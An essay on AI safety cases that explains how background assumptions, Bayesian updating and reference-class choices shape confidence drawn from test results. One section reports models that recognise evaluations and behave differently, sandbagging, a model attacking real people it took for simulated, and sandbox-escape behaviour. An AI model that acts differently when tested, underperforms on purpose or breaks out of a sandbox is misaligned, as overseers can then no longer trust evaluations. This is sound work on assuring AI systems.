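# How background evidence should be specified in AI safety cases

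## What a safety case is and what it takes for granted

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The system's developer or operator writes it, a reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether to approve the system. For decades, engineers have written safety cases for reactors, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. Since 2024, AI companies and governments have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

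A safety case is a developer's argument that the evidence shows a system is safe. Test results or a checklist of good practice are not enough without that argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that treats the system as unsafe until the argument persuades the reader otherwise. The argument always relies on things the developer did not test for this particular case, such as how earlier models behaved, what attackers can do, and whether the staff who monitor the system pay attention. If the developer is wrong about any of these, even a well-run test can fail to show that the system is safe.

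### From reactors and oil platforms to AI models

Safety cases originated in Britain. In 1957 a plutonium-production pile at Windscale caught fire, and NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces the country's first nuclear installations law and its nuclear inspectorate to that accident. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the nuclear industry's adoption of safety cases to 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted them in response to the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, which killed 167 people and destroyed a North Sea platform. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes the rules that followed. Operators had to submit a safety case for every installation, showing that they had adequate safety management and would reduce the risk from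 major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. After November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted safety case.

According to Habli and colleagues, the regulator sets the goals and leaves the means to the people who know the system because detailed rules fall behind in an industry that changes fast. The appeal for AI is easy to see, but whether the approach works is less clear. HSE found evidence of a substantial fall in offshore risk, but the industry had also launched its own safety initiatives after Piper Alpha. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but agree with critics that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking. Some safety cases have also been poor. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 service personnel, the official review described safety cases whose writers set out to argue that an aircraft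 was safe when they should have been looking for ways it might not be.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) gave the first general account of safety cases for frontier AI. It proposed that developers argue that the probability of catastrophe during a deployment period is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. That August, the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) was planning sketches of safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. It warned that anyone writing such a case would have to assume the results of experiments that nobody had yet run. Buhl and colleagues published the other general account in October.

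The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an AI safety case tends to be a verdict on a finished model, whereas a traditional safety case follows a system from design to decommissioning. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one part of the case. This criticism applies more to Clymer and colleagues than to Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to start the case during development and keep updating it. But it identifies a real weakness, because a developer who argues mostly from tests on the finished model has to bring in everything else the case needs from outside.

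### Claims, arguments, evidence and scope

The simplest common notation for safety cases is Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses it to lay out a case about cyberattacks.

A claim is a statement about the world. The top claim is the one the whole case argues for, such as "deployment poses no unacceptable risk". It is usually too broad to check directly, so developers break it into narrower claims until they reach ones they can check, such as "the model scored no higher than a trainee on this set of tasks".

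An argument is the step that joins one level of claims to the next. In decomposition, the developer splits a claim into parts, for example by arguing that there is no cyber risk because none of several specific threats is serious. In substitution, the developer uses a claim about one thing to support a claim about something similar, for example by taking a model's failure on a test suite to mean that it would fail at the real activity. Each step holds only under some condition, called a side-claim in CAE, and a reason to doubt the step is called a defeater.

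Evidence forms the bottom level of the argument and consists of test scores, experiments, expert opinions and records. Scope defines where the whole argument applies. Buhl and colleagues include in it the system's specification, who gets access to the system and how, which later changes require a new case, how long the case stays valid, and the assumptions it rests on.

### Direct evidence and background evidence

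Direct evidence consists of results from the system the case is about. Background evidence is the information a developer takes as given when interpreting those results. Whether a fact is direct or background evidence depends on how it is used. For example, the score of last year's model on a hacking test was direct evidence in last year's safety case but is background evidence in this year's.

The most familiar kind of background evidence is the record of earlier models. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues supported one branch of their cyber argument by noting that earlier releases of language models had not led to novel types of cyberattack. A developer who reuses their template in 2026 cannot assume that this is still true.

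Threat intelligence covers who the attackers are, what skills they have and which methods they use. Developers get much of it from government agencies and industry groups. Goemans and colleagues point out that some attack methods stay secret for national security reasons, so the developer's list of threats may have gaps that the developer doesn't know about.

Safety cases also make assumptions about human oversight. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. This reduces risk only if that person reads the flags in time and judges them well. They list no evidence on either point, though they offer the sketch only as an illustration. AISI says of the cyber template that a full safety case might also have to argue that the organisation has a sound safety culture and that the relevant staff have the right training.

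A safety case can rely on published findings from research done outside the developer. Goemans and colleagues take most of their threat scenarios from earlier risk modelling. They also rely on research suggesting that fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) would reveal any abilities a model was hiding, unless its capabilities had jumped suddenly. Clymer and colleagues are more cautious, and describe the assumptions behind using fine-tuning this way as poorly understood.

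Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps. Experts help decide which capabilities count as dangerous, and they estimate how well a real attacker would do on a test when nobody has run the experiment. *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation issued to its inspectors in June 2026, lists expert judgement without "sufficient rigour and challenge" as a symptom of a poor safety case.

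In practice, this material is scattered through a safety case. Buhl and colleagues treat assumptions as part of the scope and expert consultation as part of the evidence, while Goemans and colleagues turn many assumptions into side-claims and leave at least one in a footnote. ONR is stricter and asks the writer to clearly identify the key assumptions, the basis for each, and how sensitive the case is to them.

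### One inability argument, from test score to top claim

An inability argument is the claim that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. It is the simplest argument for safety, and in 2024 developers mostly relied on it, whether or not they said so. In a small example based on the template by Goemans and colleagues, a developer gives a model a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The model scores below the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer wants to conclude that releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk, and takes something for granted at each step of the argument.

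1. The model scored below apprentice level, so it cannot do these tasks at apprentice level. This assumes that the testers drew out the best the model could do, with good prompts, tools and fine-tuning. It also assumes that the model did not underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.
2. The model cannot do these tasks, so it cannot turn someone without cyber skills into a competent attacker on, say, a power grid. This assumes that the exercises resemble real attacks and that someone has measured or estimated the apprentice's level correctly. It also assumes that the evaluators did not pick tasks at which the model happens to be bad, which commercial pressure gives them a reason to do.
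3. The model cannot help with this attack, so it cannot help with other known kinds. The developer is supposed to have tested the easiest dangerous scenarios, on the theory that a model that fails at those will fail at harder ones. The assumption is that these really are the easiest.
4. Known attacks pose no unacceptable risk, so cyberattacks in general pose none. No one can test for attacks that no one has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for them after release and to withdraw the model if necessary. This assumes that the developer notices the harm before it is done, and that a company would in fact pull a profitable product.
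5. The model is incapable today, so it will stay incapable for as long as it is in use. Users may build better software around it or train it further. Buhl and colleagues deal with this by adding a buffer for a year of expected improvement in such software and in prompting, which is only as good as the forecast behind it.
6. Cyber risk is acceptable, and so are the other risks, so the top claim is true. This assumes that the developer has thought of every major type of risk, and that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

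Goemans and colleagues deserve credit for writing down most of these assumptions, since a bare test report would omit nearly all of them. But they give no evidence for three claims of completeness. The first is that attacks are either conventional or novel, which is harmless because it is true by definition. The other two could be false. One is that they have identified every aspect of the test tasks that matters, and the other is that poor testing technique and sandbagging are the only important ways to underestimate a model.

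The test score itself does its work in step 1. Nearly everything above that comes from the background.

### Putting a number on confidence

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true once the evidence supports it, but acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They suggest assigning probabilities to claims and carrying them up through the argument. Clymer and colleagues also offer this as an option. It requires little notation.

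Write C for the claim, E for the direct evidence and K for the background evidence. P(C | K) is the prior: how probable the claim is given the background alone, before anyone looks at the test. P(C | E, K) is the posterior, the probability of the claim once the test result is in. It is also what confidence in the claim means when someone expresses it as a number. Getting from one to the other takes the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false:

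likelihood ratio = P(E | C, K) / P(E | not-C, K)

Bayes' rule then gives the update. It is easiest in odds, where a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Let C be the claim that the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding software flaws, and let E be the model scoring below apprentice level. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the record of similar earlier models makes C 80% probable before the test. Suppose also that a model without the ability would score below that level 95% of the time, and a model with the ability would do so 10% of the time, because the testers prompted it badly or it was sandbagging.

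Of 1,000 such models, 800 lack the ability, and 760 of those score below the line. The other 200 have it, and 20 of those score below the line. So 760 of the 780 low-scoring models lack the ability, which gives a posterior of about 97.4%. Working in odds gives the same answer. The prior odds are 4 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, so the posterior odds are 38 to 1.

That leaves a 2.6% chance that the model has the ability. To reduce this to 0.1% from the same prior, the developer would need a likelihood ratio of about 250, which means the test would have to miss a capable model fewer than four times in a thousand. This standard is stricter than the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example, because theirs limits the chance of catastrophe, and a capable model need not cause one. But it shows roughly how strong a test has to be when the tolerable risk is small.

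The test showed only that the score fell below the line. The 80%, the 95% and the 10% all came from K. Two people could both read the test correctly and still reach different levels of confidence, because they have different views of earlier models, or of how often testers miss a capability, and so put different numbers into the same formula.

This arithmetic can make guesswork look like measurement. For that reason, Goemans and colleagues decline to set a numerical limit on overall risk, even though they want probabilities on individual claims. But a safety case without numbers still depends on K, and the dependence is harder to see.

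So a developer has to decide what to state about K, in enough detail for a reviewer to check it. That depends partly on how much confidence changes when K changes, since an assumption that barely affects the answer needs less defending than one that decides it. A harder problem is that developers choose which tests to run and which results to report, and a formal method for weighing arguments has to account for that selection.

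## How the background decides what a test result shows

A safety case can report high confidence in a claim even if its tests added nothing to that confidence. Suppose the record of earlier models makes a claim 95% probable. The developer then runs a test that safe and unsafe models are equally likely to pass, and the model passes. The claim is still 95% probable. If the developer publishes only that figure, readers can't tell this test from one that raised confidence from 50% to 95%.

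*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which introduced a method for building and assessing safety cases, describes a similar problem in software testing. Engineers use a test oracle, which decides whether each test came out right. They checked it thoroughly against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed a little, and the old checks did not cover the new requirements. Unless the engineers know more about how the oracle works, those checks are no evidence that it works for the new requirements, because a faulty oracle could have done as well in them as a sound one. An assessor might still call confidence in the oracle high because the checks were thorough. AI developers face the same objection if they use an automated grader that they checked only on last year's model.

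People also confuse confidence and support in the other direction. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) discusses a standard puzzle about a disease that affects 1% of a population. The test never misses a case, but it gives 10% of healthy people a positive result. Someone who tests positive has roughly a 9% chance of having the disease, yet people who try the puzzle answer 85% on average. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that people are instead judging how strongly the result points to the disease. A large number is a fair answer to that question, since a positive result makes the disease about nine times as probable. An assessor who puts "90% confidence" on a safety claim may likewise be reporting how strongly the evidence supports the claim rather than how probable the claim is.

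### Four measures of support

A confirmation measure is a formula for how strongly evidence supports a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, and four of them matter here. With the background K written in, they are:

- Keynes (1921): log [ P(C | E, K) / P(C | K) ]
- Eells (1982): P(C | E, K) − P(C | K)
- Good, from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing: log [ P(E | C, K) / P(E | not-C, K) ]
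- Kemeny and Oppenheim (1952): [ P(E | C, K) − P(E | not-C, K) ] / [ P(E | C, K) + P(E | not-C, K) ]

All four measures are positive when the evidence supports the claim, negative when it counts against it, and zero when it makes no difference. Keynes's measure depends on the proportional change in the claim's probability, and Eells's on the change in percentage points. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure rescales the same ratio to run from −1 to 1, so it always ranks evidence in the same order as Good's.

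The other measures can differ on which evidence is strongest, as these invented figures show. For Keynes and Good, the table gives the ratio before taking the logarithm.

| Change in confidence | Keynes | Eells | Good | Kemeny-Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 5.0 | 0.04 | 5.2 | 0.68 |
| 50% to 90% | 1.8 | 0.40 | 9.0 | 0.80 |
| 90% to 99% | 1.1 | 0.09 | 11.0 | 0.83 |

The rise from 1% to 5% is the largest by Keynes's measure, the rise from 50% to 90% by Eells's, and the rise from 90% to 99% by Good's. Good's measure suits safety cases best, because what matters there is usually the small chance that the claim is false. Going from 90% to 99% cuts that chance tenfold, but Keynes's ratio for it is only 1.1. With a prior of 90%, that ratio can't exceed about 1.11, however strong the evidence is.

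Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting with Keynes's measure and then using one like Good's to check that the evidence discriminates between the claim and its negation. They expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong, but this is less reliable for claims with high priors, which are common in safety cases. Their better reason for using more than one measure is that each requires the assessor to answer a different question. Good's requires an estimate of how often an unsafe model would have produced the same result, which a developer building a case for safety may never have considered.

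Good's measure also needs no prior, which is why *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (Halpern and Pucella, 2003) adopts a version of it. In their example, a coin that is either fair or double-headed lands heads 20 times in a row. The likelihood ratio is about a million to one in favour of a double-headed coin, whatever anyone believed beforehand. But if the coin was drawn from a barrel of a billion fair coins and one double-headed one, it is still almost certainly fair. Two reviewers with different priors can therefore agree on how much a test contributed. They still need to agree on how an unsafe model would have done on it, and that estimate is part of K. Halpern and Pucella omit background knowledge from their formulas for simplicity, but note in a footnote that confirmation is usually relative to it.

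The choice of claim in the formula also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful", and recommend assessing evidence against the useful ones. For example, a low score on hacking exercises is much stronger evidence about how well a model does such exercises than about whether it could carry out real attacks.

Evidence can support a claim with several parts without supporting every part. Drawing an ace from a pack of cards supports the claim that the card is the ace of hearts, which implies that the card is red, but the ace is no evidence that the card is red. Similarly, a low hacking score raises the probability of the combined claim that a model is weak at hacking and that staff monitor its users closely, even though the score is no evidence about the monitoring. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want support for every part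 of such a claim.

### When a pass counts against safety

Changing K can even turn evidence for a claim into evidence against it. The statistician I. J. Good showed this in 1967 with an example about crows, which Bloomfield and Rushby retell with ravens. An observer knows that they live in one of two worlds. One has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. The claim is that all crows are black. The observer picks a bird at random from their world, and it is a black crow.

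Picking a black crow here is evidence against the claim that all crows are black, because the observer is about ten times as likely to pick one in the world that has 1,000 of them, where the claim is false. If the two worlds started out equally probable, confidence in the claim drops from 50% to about 9%. If the observer had instead picked only from among the crows, a black one would have been certain in the world where the claim is true and 99.9% probable in the other, so it would have supported the claim very slightly. Whether a black crow counts for or against the claim depends on what the observer knows about the two worlds and about how they picked the bird.

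The same thing can happen with an AI test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe model passes with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.30. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 and raises confidence that the model is safe from 0.80 to 0.93. Now suppose that, according to the background evidence, an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well during it, so it also passes with probability 0.95. The ratio is then 1, and confidence stays at 0.80 whether the model passes or fails.

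A pass can even lower confidence that a model is safe. If safe models make honest mistakes and pass with probability 0.90, while unsafe ones are so careful during tests that they pass with probability 0.99, the ratio is 0.91 and a pass lowers confidence slightly, to 0.78. A single failure would raise confidence to almost 0.98, because safe models would fail ten times as often as unsafe ones. No regulator should approve a model because it failed a safety test, so a developer whose background assumptions lead to this result needs a different test.

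In practice nobody knows exactly how unsafe models behave in tests. Let r be the chance that an unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well because of it, and suppose that it then passes as often as a safe model. In the original example this gives:

P(pass | unsafe, K) = 0.30 + 0.65r

A pass raises confidence from 0.80 to 0.93 if r is 0, to 0.86 if r is 0.5, and to only 0.81 if r is 0.9. A pass looks the same in each case, so the developer has to get r from other evidence.

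### How often models recognise tests

Recent evidence makes it hard to assume that r is small. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic also found that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

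OpenAI's models show the same trend. The commentator thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If tests become more misleading with each generation, thezvi argues, equal scores suggest that the new model is worse than the old one.

But the 96% figure is not r, because a model can suspect a test and behave the same anyway, and because r describes unsafe models, which Mythos 5.2 may not be. A safety case needs evidence of how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and there is much less of that. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity to review transcripts of its automated audits, and judged that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of them, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's documentation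 for the model gives little or no information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect directly. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. peralice put it in an environment with an obvious way to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line took the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This is a few days' work, the result comes from one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it is the kind of comparison a safety case needs. If it held generally, a test that announced itself would find only a fifth of the cheating that the same model does when nobody mentions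 a test.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs from a coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. It also reports that the models said they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

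The models' beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more than whether they recognized that they were being tested. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that it was about resisting planted malicious instructions, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warnings for such instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models is a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models. But a developer can't correct for test recognition by lowering every score by a fixed amount, because the error can go in either direction.

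Reviewers who agree about the results can therefore disagree about safety. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. That is a huge improvement if both models behave in tests as they do in real use, but it means much less if the newer model has mainly become better at spotting tests. AISI and Anthropic had a similar dispute in October, before Mythos 5.2 came out. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

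When a model thinks a test isn't real, bad results are stronger evidence than good ones. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks nothing is real. This seems right, because a model that reaches that belief for bad reasons in a test could do the same in real use.

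Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The report is right to show reviewers this assumption, though prevalence is easier to measure than the other half of the problem.

### What a second test adds

A developer who doubts one test will usually run another. How much the new result adds depends on what the first one already showed. Call the two results E1 and E2. There are two ways to write the probability that C and E2 are both true, given E1 and K, and they must be equal:

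P(C | E2, E1, K) × P(E2 | E1, K) = P(E2 | C, E1, K) × P(C | E1, K)

Rearranging gives the formula that Bloomfield and Rushby use:

P(C | E2, E1, K) / P(C | E1, K) = P(E2 | C, E1, K) / P(E2 | E1, K)

The left side is the factor by which E2 raises confidence in the claim once E1 is taken into account. The right side is large when E2 is likely if the claim is true but would otherwise be surprising, even to someone who knows about E1. Another success on the same kind of test would not be surprising, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend following successful software tests with something different, such as static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it.

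In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 models are safe, and 760 of those pass the first test, along with 60 of the 200 unsafe ones. If the second test closely resembles the first, unsafe models that passed once might pass again 90% of the time, while safe models still pass 95% of the time. That leaves 722 safe models and 54 unsafe ones, so confidence that a model is safe rises only from 92.7% to 93.0%. If the second test is different enough that unsafe models pass it 30% of the time regardless of how they did on the first, 18 unsafe models remain and confidence rises to 97.6%. A developer whose model passed ten near-copies of the first test, and who treated them as independent, would claim a likelihood ratio of about 100,000.

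Tests on different subjects may still not be diverse, because diversity depends on whether the things that could make one result misleading would also affect the other. For example, a model that recognises both a hacking test and a biology test as tests can pass both for that reason.

OpenAI uses three kinds of evidence: fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models during training and real use, and auditor agents, which are AI systems that keep changing tasks and environments in search of misbehaviour. Each has weaknesses. For example, monitors miss some misbehaviour, and OpenAI's researchers don't use models the way the public does. Some weaknesses are shared. OpenAI also replays real conversations to new models with simulated tool responses, but inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the situation is artificial, which is also a problem with ordinary tests. Observing live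 use avoids this problem more fully, but a rare failure may take a long time to appear.

### Evidence that is already in the background

The developer already knows most of the evidence in a safety case before anyone writes it. Taken literally, the confirmation measures imply that evidence already known can't support any claim, a puzzle that the philosopher Clark Glymour posed in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). If K already includes E, then P(E | K) is 1, and E is certain whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, the posterior equals the prior, and all four measures give zero.

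Glymour's example was Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that it shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains the difference. Physicists counted this as strong evidence for the theory, although nobody had learned anything new about Mercury.

The philosopher Daniel Garber answered that physicists had learned something, namely that the theory implies the orbit. This answer fits Einstein's case well. It might also fit a developer who works out that a new theory of model behaviour explains an old incident. But it doesn't help when a developer cites a familiar record for what it plainly shows.

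Others propose removing the evidence E from the background K and asking how strongly E would support the claim for someone who hadn't heard of it. It is hard to decide what else to remove, because a developer who had never seen last year's results would have trained this year's model differently and designed different tests.

For a safety case, removing E is good enough, because the practical danger is counting the same evidence twice. The record of earlier models supports a claim about the next one, to a degree that depends on which systems count as similar. The developer can include that record in the prior or present it as separate evidence, but not both. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and the record multiplies the odds by 4. This gives the prior of 0.80 used above, and a test with a ratio of 3.2 then raises confidence to 0.93. If the developer starts from 0.80 and also lists the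 record as supporting evidence, the same test raises confidence to 0.98. Double counting alone has reduced the apparent chance that the claim is false from 7% to 2%.

It is easy to count the same evidence twice by accident. Anthropic makes several claims to support its view that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. One rests on experience with its earlier models and another on its alignment assessment of the current ones. These two claims provide separate support only if the assessors didn't already rely on that experience when they interpreted the assessment.

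### Grades or numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities to explain what support means, but in most cases they advise assessors to grade evidence as low, medium or high. This can be enough. In the oracle example, an assessor can see that the evidence is worthless by asking how a faulty oracle would have done, without estimating any probabilities. Asking this also leads the assessor to look for evidence against the claim, which Bloomfield and Rushby value as a remedy for confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting evidence as support for what one already believes.

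They also warn against choosing one confirmation measure and using its score as a rigid pass mark, but they recommend trying different numbers to see how much the answer changes, as a way of training judgement. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the Bloomfield and Rushby method to the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They found confidence hard to quantify, but concluded that trying to quantify it can improve the safety case.

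A grade of "high" is ambiguous unless the assessor says whether it describes confidence in the claim or support from the evidence. It also covers too wide a range. Likelihood ratios of 20 and 250 might both count as high, but in the earlier hacking example only a ratio of 250 would reduce the chance of a missed capability to 0.1%. Grades are good enough for rejecting worthless evidence, but when the tolerable risk is as small as 0.1%, the developer needs at least a range for the ratio. Most of the data for that range will have to come from earlier models.

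## How much data from earlier systems can move confidence

A developer usually has far more test data on its earlier models than on the one it wants to release. How far those data should move confidence depends on how closely the new model resembles the old ones, which no test score can determine. In the example below, changing only the assumed resemblance moves confidence in the same claim from under 1% to over 99.9%, with the new model's test results held fixed.

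### The reference class problem

To estimate a probability from past records, an analyst has to choose a reference class, which is a group of earlier systems or events. Any single case belongs to many such groups, and their records differ. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell a philosophers' example in which only 10 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo paid. The crowd included 10 boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and 3 Canadians, 2 of whom paid. The chance that Alfred, the only Canadian scout, didn't pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 33% based on the Canadians and 10% based on the scouts.

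These figures settle the question. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so somebody is in both groups, and that can only be Alfred. It's worth checking what several records jointly imply before choosing between them, though a developer's records will rarely be this conclusive.

The traditional advice, which Roth and Tolbert trace to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable data. Narrower classes contain closer matches but fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only the case in question.

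A new AI model fits at least four plausible reference classes. Earlier models from the same developer probably share much of its data and safety training, but there are only a few of them. Models of the same size are more likely to have similar abilities. Models trained by the same method may have learned the same ways of cheating. The class of all models to date has the most data, but many of those models were too weak to do the harm in question, so their clean records are weak evidence about the new model.

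Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions at once. If two forecasting models disagree about a large share of cases, the outcomes in those cases will show that at least one model is wrong, and the forecaster can correct it. A developer with millions of test runs can use this method to predict which tasks an AI system will fail. But the developer has only a few earlier systems, so the method does little to show which of them the next system will resemble.

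### A worked example

Let q be the new model's failure rate, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen run. The claim is that q is below 1 in 1,000, and the model has completed 1,000 test runs without a failure. We assume for now that the runs are independent and typical of real use.

A uniform prior treats every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It belongs to a family called Beta distributions. In Beta(a, b), the probability density at each value of q is proportional to:

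q^(a−1) × (1 − q)^(b−1)

When a and b both equal 1, the Beta(a, b) density is constant, so Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior. The probability of a particular sequence with f failures and s successes is q^f × (1 − q)^s. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, which adds f to a and s to b. With the uniform prior, the posterior is therefore Beta(1 + f, 1 + s).

After 1,000 clean runs, the posterior is Beta(1, 1,001). When a is 1, the probability that q is below 0.001 is 1 − 0.999^b, which here is 1 − 0.999^1001, or about 63%.

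Now suppose that an earlier model completed 10,000 runs without failing. The statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described a way to include such data in 2000, called a power prior, which medical researchers use to borrow results from earlier trials. It raises the probability of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1. If the old model had f0 failures and s0 successes, the posterior becomes:

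Beta(1 + w × f0 + f, 1 + w × s0 + s)

A weight of 0 excludes the old model's runs, and a weight of 1 counts them as if the new model had done them. At a weight of 0.1, the 10,000 old runs count as 1,000 new ones, the posterior is Beta(1, 2,001), and confidence rises to about 86%. At a weight of 1, the posterior is Beta(1, 11,001), and confidence is about 99.998%.

If the old model had instead failed 20 times in its 10,000 runs, full weight would give Beta(21, 10,981). The probability that q is below 0.001 would then equal the probability of at least 21 failures in 11,001 runs at a failure rate of exactly 0.001. Only about 11 failures would be expected at that rate, so confidence would be about 0.5%.

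Here are the same sums for four reference classes, with invented records. Without any earlier data, confidence would be 63%.

| Reference class | Failures in 10,000 runs | Confidence at full weight | Confidence at one-tenth weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's previous model | 0 | 99.998% | 86% |
| Models trained the same way | 5 | 96% | 74% |
| Models of the same size | 10 | 54% | 59% |
| All models to date | 20 | 0.5% | 32% |

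A lower weight narrows the range but doesn't remove it. The developer can't use the new model's clean runs to rule out the last row either, because a model that fails twice in 1,000 runs on average still completes 1,000 runs without failing about 13% of the time.

### What the weight leaves out

With the clean record of 10,000 runs, the developer needs a weight of 0.20 to reach 95% confidence and 0.36 to reach 99%. Choosing one of these weights over the other seems hard to defend. An honest developer would show the result for a range of weights, which is easy to do.

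A fixed weight also fails when the old record is very large. At a weight of 0.01, a million clean runs count as 10,000, so confidence is again 99.998%, even though that weight was meant to treat the old model as barely relevant. The developer learns more about the old model from extra runs, but they don't make the new model any more similar to it. This matters for AI because automated tests are easy to repeat.

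The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that this assumption can make the results "extremely optimistic". If failures come in clusters, software can get through a long test without failing even though its failure rate is too high.

### Generic and plant data in nuclear risk assessment

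Nuclear engineers have a better way to set the weight of earlier data. To assess a plant, they need failure rates for its pumps, valves and generators, many of which have rarely or never failed there. They therefore start with data from across the industry and update it with the plant's own record. They make the prior based on industry data wide enough to cover the differences between plants. If plants vary a lot, thousands of demands across the industry may carry no more weight than a hundred at the plant itself.

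Suppose the generic prior for a backup generator, again with invented figures, is Beta(0.5, 99.5), which has an average failure rate of 0.5% and carries about as much weight as 100 demands. If the generator fails once in its own 100 demands, the posterior is Beta(1.5, 198.5), with an average of 0.75%. The two records are compatible, and the posterior is a reasonable compromise between them.

If it fails five times, the same formula gives an average of 2.75%. That is more than five times the industry's rate and only about half the plant's own, so neither record supports it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2003) has analysts check for this kind of conflict by calculating how probable the plant's results were under the prior. Here, the probability of five or more failures was only about 1%. The analyst should then find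 out whether someone recorded the data wrongly, the prior is too narrow, or this generator differs from the rest of the industry's. If it does differ, the generic data should count for much less.

AI developers can copy the check more easily than the weighting. The nuclear industry can measure how much plants differ because it has hundreds of reactors with similar equipment. A developer with six earlier models, each trained differently, has little data for estimating how much models differ. But the check can miss a real difference when the new model has had few tests, as with the 13% above.

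### Conservative Bayesian inference

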